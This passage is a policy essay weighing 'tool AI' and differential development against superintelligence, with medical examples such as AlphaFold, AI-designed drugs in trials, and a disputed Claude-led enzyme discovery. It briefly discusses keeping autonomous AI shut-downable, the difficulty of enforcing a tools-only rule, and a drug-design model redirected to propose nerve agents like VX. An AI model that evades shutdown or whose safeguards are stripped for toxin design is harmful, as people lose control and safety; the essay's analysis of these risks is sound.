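Differential development means speeding up safer or protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom introduced the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought people probably could not prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but could influence which technologies came first. For instance, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostic tests to be developed early, and new biological weapons as late as possible.

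Sandbrink and colleagues (2022) later divided the technologies worth speeding up into three kinds. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology less harmful, defensive technologies protect people from it, and substitutes provide much the same benefit with less risk. People who want superintelligence for the sake of health mainly need a substitute. Suppose, with invented figures, that superintelligence is fifteen years away and that good treatments for most cancers are twenty years away without it. If governments moved enough money and researchers to reverse those figures, voters would already have the treatments when they decided about superintelligence.

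### Tool AI

Aguirre proposes "tool AI" instead, meaning AI that people control and use without being replaced by it. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he accepts systems that are highly autonomous, general or intelligent, and with great care those that combine two of these properties, but not all three. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is very capable but only plays Go, while an auction bot acts alone but only bids. Aguirre doesn't claim that tools are harmless. He compares them to a chainsaw, and systems with all three properties to a pet tiger.

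He wants people to keep making the important decisions. When a system does act alone, its developers should state the probability of failure and justify that estimate, ideally with a mathematical proof that, for example, a person can always shut the system down. Programmers can already prove such things about short programs, but not yet about large AI systems.

In medicine, Aguirre would give biologists and chemists better tools instead of building "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses". He admits that immortality and a cure for every disease would then take longer. But he argues that almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits if people wait until superintelligence is safe. At about 62 million deaths a year, this is roughly true of a five-year wait, during which less than 4% of the world's population would die, but not of a thirty-year wait, during which nearly a quarter would.

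Medical tools can be dangerous too. In 2022 researchers at a small American company reported that they had told a drug-design program that normally avoids toxic molecules to look for them instead. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. Aguirre would restrict the public release of powerful systems, because users can remove the safeguards. Drago, who also prefers tools to replacements, wants as many people as possible to have cheap, open models, so that a few companies don't end up with all the power. Both fears are reasonable, and a government that tries to reduce one danger will probably increase the other.

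### Improving people instead of machines

Vinge proposed another alternative in 1993, intelligence amplification. Engineers would build better interfaces, software that helps groups think together, and eventually direct links to the brain. He noted that even a link carrying 100 bits a second would help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only by picking items from a menu. He thought this would be easier than building pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems when it produced the human brain.

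But he saw amplification as another way to reach the singularity, not a way to avoid it. He had hoped to conclude that it was clearly safer than building a mind from scratch, but he could not. Amplified individuals might form "a rather sinister elite", with instincts shaped by millions of years of deadly competition, and the built mind might turn out kinder.

Vinge suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won such a tournament online, against teams that included grandmasters. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds very little. If medical research goes the same way, doctors with good tools will have the advantage only for a while. However, nobody can test a drug on millions of patients overnight the way a chess program can play millions of games against itself.

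### Solar panels as a precedent

Drago uses renewable energy as his model of a successful substitute. Coal and oil were useful and harmful, so people had a reason to pay for something that did the same job with less harm. He calls this a countermarket, and expects an enormous one for tools that keep people employable as companies try to automate their jobs. For medicine, he suggests powerful narrow systems, each superhuman in one field.

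Drago bases part of his case on the learning curve, the tendency of a product to get cheaper as manufacturers make more of it. The price of solar panels has fallen by about a fifth with each doubling of total installed capacity, so ten doublings reduce it by almost 90%. He hopes for a similar effect in assistive AI, which has more potential customers than full automation. He also warns that the opportunity may not last, because once enough people have lost their jobs, they can no longer pay for the tools that would have kept them in work.

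The comparison with renewable energy is encouraging about cost but less so about refusal. Drago says renewables produce close to half of electricity, but the worldwide share is closer to a third. In 2024, solar power was cheaper than ever, yet the world burned more fossil fuel than in any earlier year. Renewables can do a great deal for the climate by winning most new customers, even if fossil fuels survive. But a substitute for superintelligence may not prevent it if even one developer builds it anyway. Cheap medical tools would make a ban on superintelligence less painful, but they couldn't replace the ban.

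### What specialised AI has achieved

The greatest success so far is predicting the shapes of proteins, which determine much of what proteins do and where a drug can attach. Experimenters had worked out roughly 200,000 structures over half a century when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold began to predict them from proteins' amino-acid sequences, often almost as accurately as an experiment. By 2022 DeepMind had released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Two of its scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

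AlphaFold cannot plan a takeover. It also took little computing power to train. Epoch AI estimates that the 2020 version used about 3 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 300 times fewer than even the draft treaty's strict training limit of 10²⁴. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, slightly exceeded that limit but used far less computing power than Aguirre would allow.

A doctor who knows a protein's shape still doesn't know whether blocking it will help anyone. To find out, companies run clinical trials, usually in three phases: safety in a few dozen people, signs of benefit in perhaps a few hundred, and proof of benefit in hundreds or thousands. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered or AI-designed drug by October 2026.

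| Drug and illness | What AI did | Stage in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, psoriasis | Helped to choose the molecule | Phase 3 complete, FDA decision due in early 2027 |
| Rentosertib, lung scarring | Found the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3, results expected in late 2029 |
| GB-0895, severe asthma | Improved an antibody | Phase 3, results expected in 2028 or 2029 |
| VRG50635, the nerve disease ALS | Identified the candidate | Failed in an early trial |

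Zasocitinib has by far the strongest evidence. Takeda (2026), the Japanese company developing it, reported that about 70% of patients taking it in each of two large trials had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on a placebo and about 30% on apremilast, an older pill. Serious adverse events were also more common with zasocitinib, at 3.0% compared with less than 1% on the placebo. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes a separate trial in which complete clearance was more than 2.5 times as common with zasocitinib as with a rival drug of the same type.

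It is less clear whether this is a success for AI. Nimbus, the company that discovered zasocitinib, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and aimed at a protein that researchers already knew was a good target. Its head of research told an interviewer that he would not use the term "first AI-approved drug".

Rentosertib has a better claim to the label but weaker results. Insilico Medicine's software picked out the protein TNIK as a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Other software then designed a molecule to block TNIK. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to get from finding the target to nominating a candidate. The review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* puts the usual time at three to five years.

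The phase 2 trial had 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks. AJMC's *AI derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial* reports that the amount of air patients on the highest dose could breathe out rose by 98 ml on average, while in the placebo group it fell by 20 ml. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 11 to 186 ml for the drug and from −116 to 76 ml for the placebo. A rough calculation from these intervals gives a difference between the groups of 119 ml, plus or minus 130, so chance could still explain it. The phase 3 trial, with 320 patients treated for a year, should show whether the effect is real.

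### What still takes the time

Developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). Insilico saved perhaps two or three of those years. Even if software had found the molecule in an afternoon, patients would still have to take it for 52 weeks to show its effects over that period.

Most of the waste comes from drugs that fail. According to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, the industry spends about $140 billion a year on human trials, but regulators approve only around 12% of candidates. AI has not clearly improved these odds. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis in which 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1, well above the average, but only 40% passed phase 2, about the same as other drugs. PYMNTS's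 *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives AI drugs a clearer advantage, with 45% passing phase 2 compared with 29% across the industry. The two accounts differ more about ordinary drugs than about AI ones, and both rely on few cases.

If the optimistic figures hold, AI would raise the phase 1 success rate from 70% to 85% and the phase 2 rate from 29% to 45%. With nothing else changed, the share of candidates that win approval would rise from 12% to about 23%. This would nearly double the number of new drugs for the same number of trials, a large gain for a tool, though about three in four candidates would still fail.

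The Nobel-winning chemist Michael Levitt told a meeting in Shanghai that there are good computer models for atoms and proteins, but "we don't have good computer models for patients". Some companies are trying to build models of patients. One start-up, BioinvestGPT, gave Reuters advance predictions for several prominent trials, and five of the first six were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about 11% of the time, so the result is promising but not yet impressive.

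Ageing is the hardest case. Suppose a pill halved the death rate of sixty-year-olds, from 1% a year to 0.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need to follow about 9,300 people for one year or 1,900 for five. Governments could pay for the larger, faster trial without any AI. But neither trial could show that people will live to 150. Researchers could look for an early sign of slower ageing, such as a change in the blood, but early signs can mislead, as immune-cell counts did in the Concorde trial of AZT. Manufacturing also adds delay, particularly for antibodies such as GB-0895, which companies have to produce in living cells.

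These delays limit what tool AI can do for people who are ill now, but they also mean that a superintelligence might not cure those people as quickly as Bostrom's calculation assumes.

### General models and a disputed enzyme

General models such as Claude also contribute to medicine, so far mostly by doing office work and searching data. Buntz (2025), in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences*, reports Anthropic's claim that Novo Nordisk cut the time needed for clinical study documents from over ten weeks to ten minutes. This would be useful if true, but the study itself still takes as long as before.

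In September 2026 Anthropic announced a more ambitious project. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for unusual examples of one type of enzyme. One agent noticed a string of short repeated sequences next to two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Human scientists did the laboratory experiments.

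Nobody yet knows what the system does. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the geneticist Aaron Engelhart calls the results very interesting but preliminary, and points out that they don't demonstrate gene editing. Other scientists had not yet reviewed the results.

Then Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years and had made the central finding more than a year earlier but had not published it. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the group's members had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key results with it in the process. Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on those results. Anthropic says it did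 not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists cannot see them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that the company used his work.

The case is relevant to tool AI whoever deserves the credit. If Mestre is right about the dates, a few scientists with Claude as an assistant reached the result before 950 agents did, although it took them years and the agents a day. The case also shows how hard Aguirre's line would be to enforce. The same family of models served as an assistant in Copenhagen and as a largely independent research team in California, so a rule that allowed only tools would have to cover how people run models as well as which ones they build.

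### The vacuum cleaner and the robot

Barnett and colleagues think tool AI, which assists people, will lose in the market to systems that replace them. They use cleaning as an example. A cleaner with a vacuum or a robotic arm still has to be in each room, whereas a manufacturer could make a thousand robots that do the whole job and clean a thousand rooms at once. They think the same reasoning applies to nearly every job.

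This argument is strong where human work is the bottleneck, as it was in the search through the DNA database. The search would have taken an expert weeks or months, but the agents could divide it among themselves. Anyone who insisted on having a person read each sequence would have fallen far behind.

Suppose that a drug takes twelve years, four for research done by people and eight for trials, review and building a factory. A tool that makes the researchers four times as fast reduces the total to nine years. Replacing them with machines that need no time at all reduces it to eight. The tool accounts for three of the four years saved, so a society that used it but refused the machines would still get the drug, one year later.

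Laws can also protect human work. Airliners can fly most of a route and even land automatically, but regulators still require two pilots. A hospital may keep a doctor to sign prescriptions because a court needs somebody to hold responsible. This is a weaker barrier than the length of a clinical trial, because legislators can remove it, and a country that did might attract patients from others.

Barnett and colleagues' best reply would be that automation can help choose better drugs as well as speed up their development. If a superintelligence picked candidates so well that 60% won approval instead of 12%, the same number of trials would yield five times as many medicines. It could also run many more projects at once, though each would still need patients and money. Nobody has good evidence on whether specialised models of the human body could come close to that success rate without superintelligence.

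Full automation might also leave some people unable to afford the cures. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett himself guessed there was a one-in-three chance that wages would fall below subsistence level within twenty years. Mechanize expects taxes, investments and charity to support people instead. They may, but a patient without an income would depend on other people's generosity for medicine. With tool AI, she might have been able to buy it with her own wages.

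### What redirection could change

Better tools can also bring general AI closer. Vinge expected advances in AI and in intelligence amplification to contribute to each other, and they have. The Google researchers who invented the transformer were working on machine translation. Programming assistants, which are tools by most definitions, now write much of the code for the next generation of models.

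AI tools differ greatly in how much they speed up AI research. A program that predicts how proteins fold does little for it, while a program that writes software speeds it up directly. A government that wanted the cures without the singularity would do better to fund protein models, medical data and large trials than to subsidise AI in general. AI companies are unlikely to make that choice themselves, because programmers are among their best customers.

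Redirection could change when people want superintelligence. In Bostrom's model, the people with the least time left want to launch at once, so a drug that gave them another ten or fifteen years could lead them to support delay. If ordinary medicine could deal with most cancers and heart disease, the main health benefit left for superintelligence would be a much longer life, which most Americans told Pew they did not want.

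Using narrower AI to find cures could also steer development towards many limited systems with people in charge of them. But armies, banks and software companies would still want general AI even if every hospital had excellent tools. And no one can promise patients that narrower systems will produce cures in time. Someone who learns today that she has pulmonary fibrosis may not live to see the results of the rentosertib trial.
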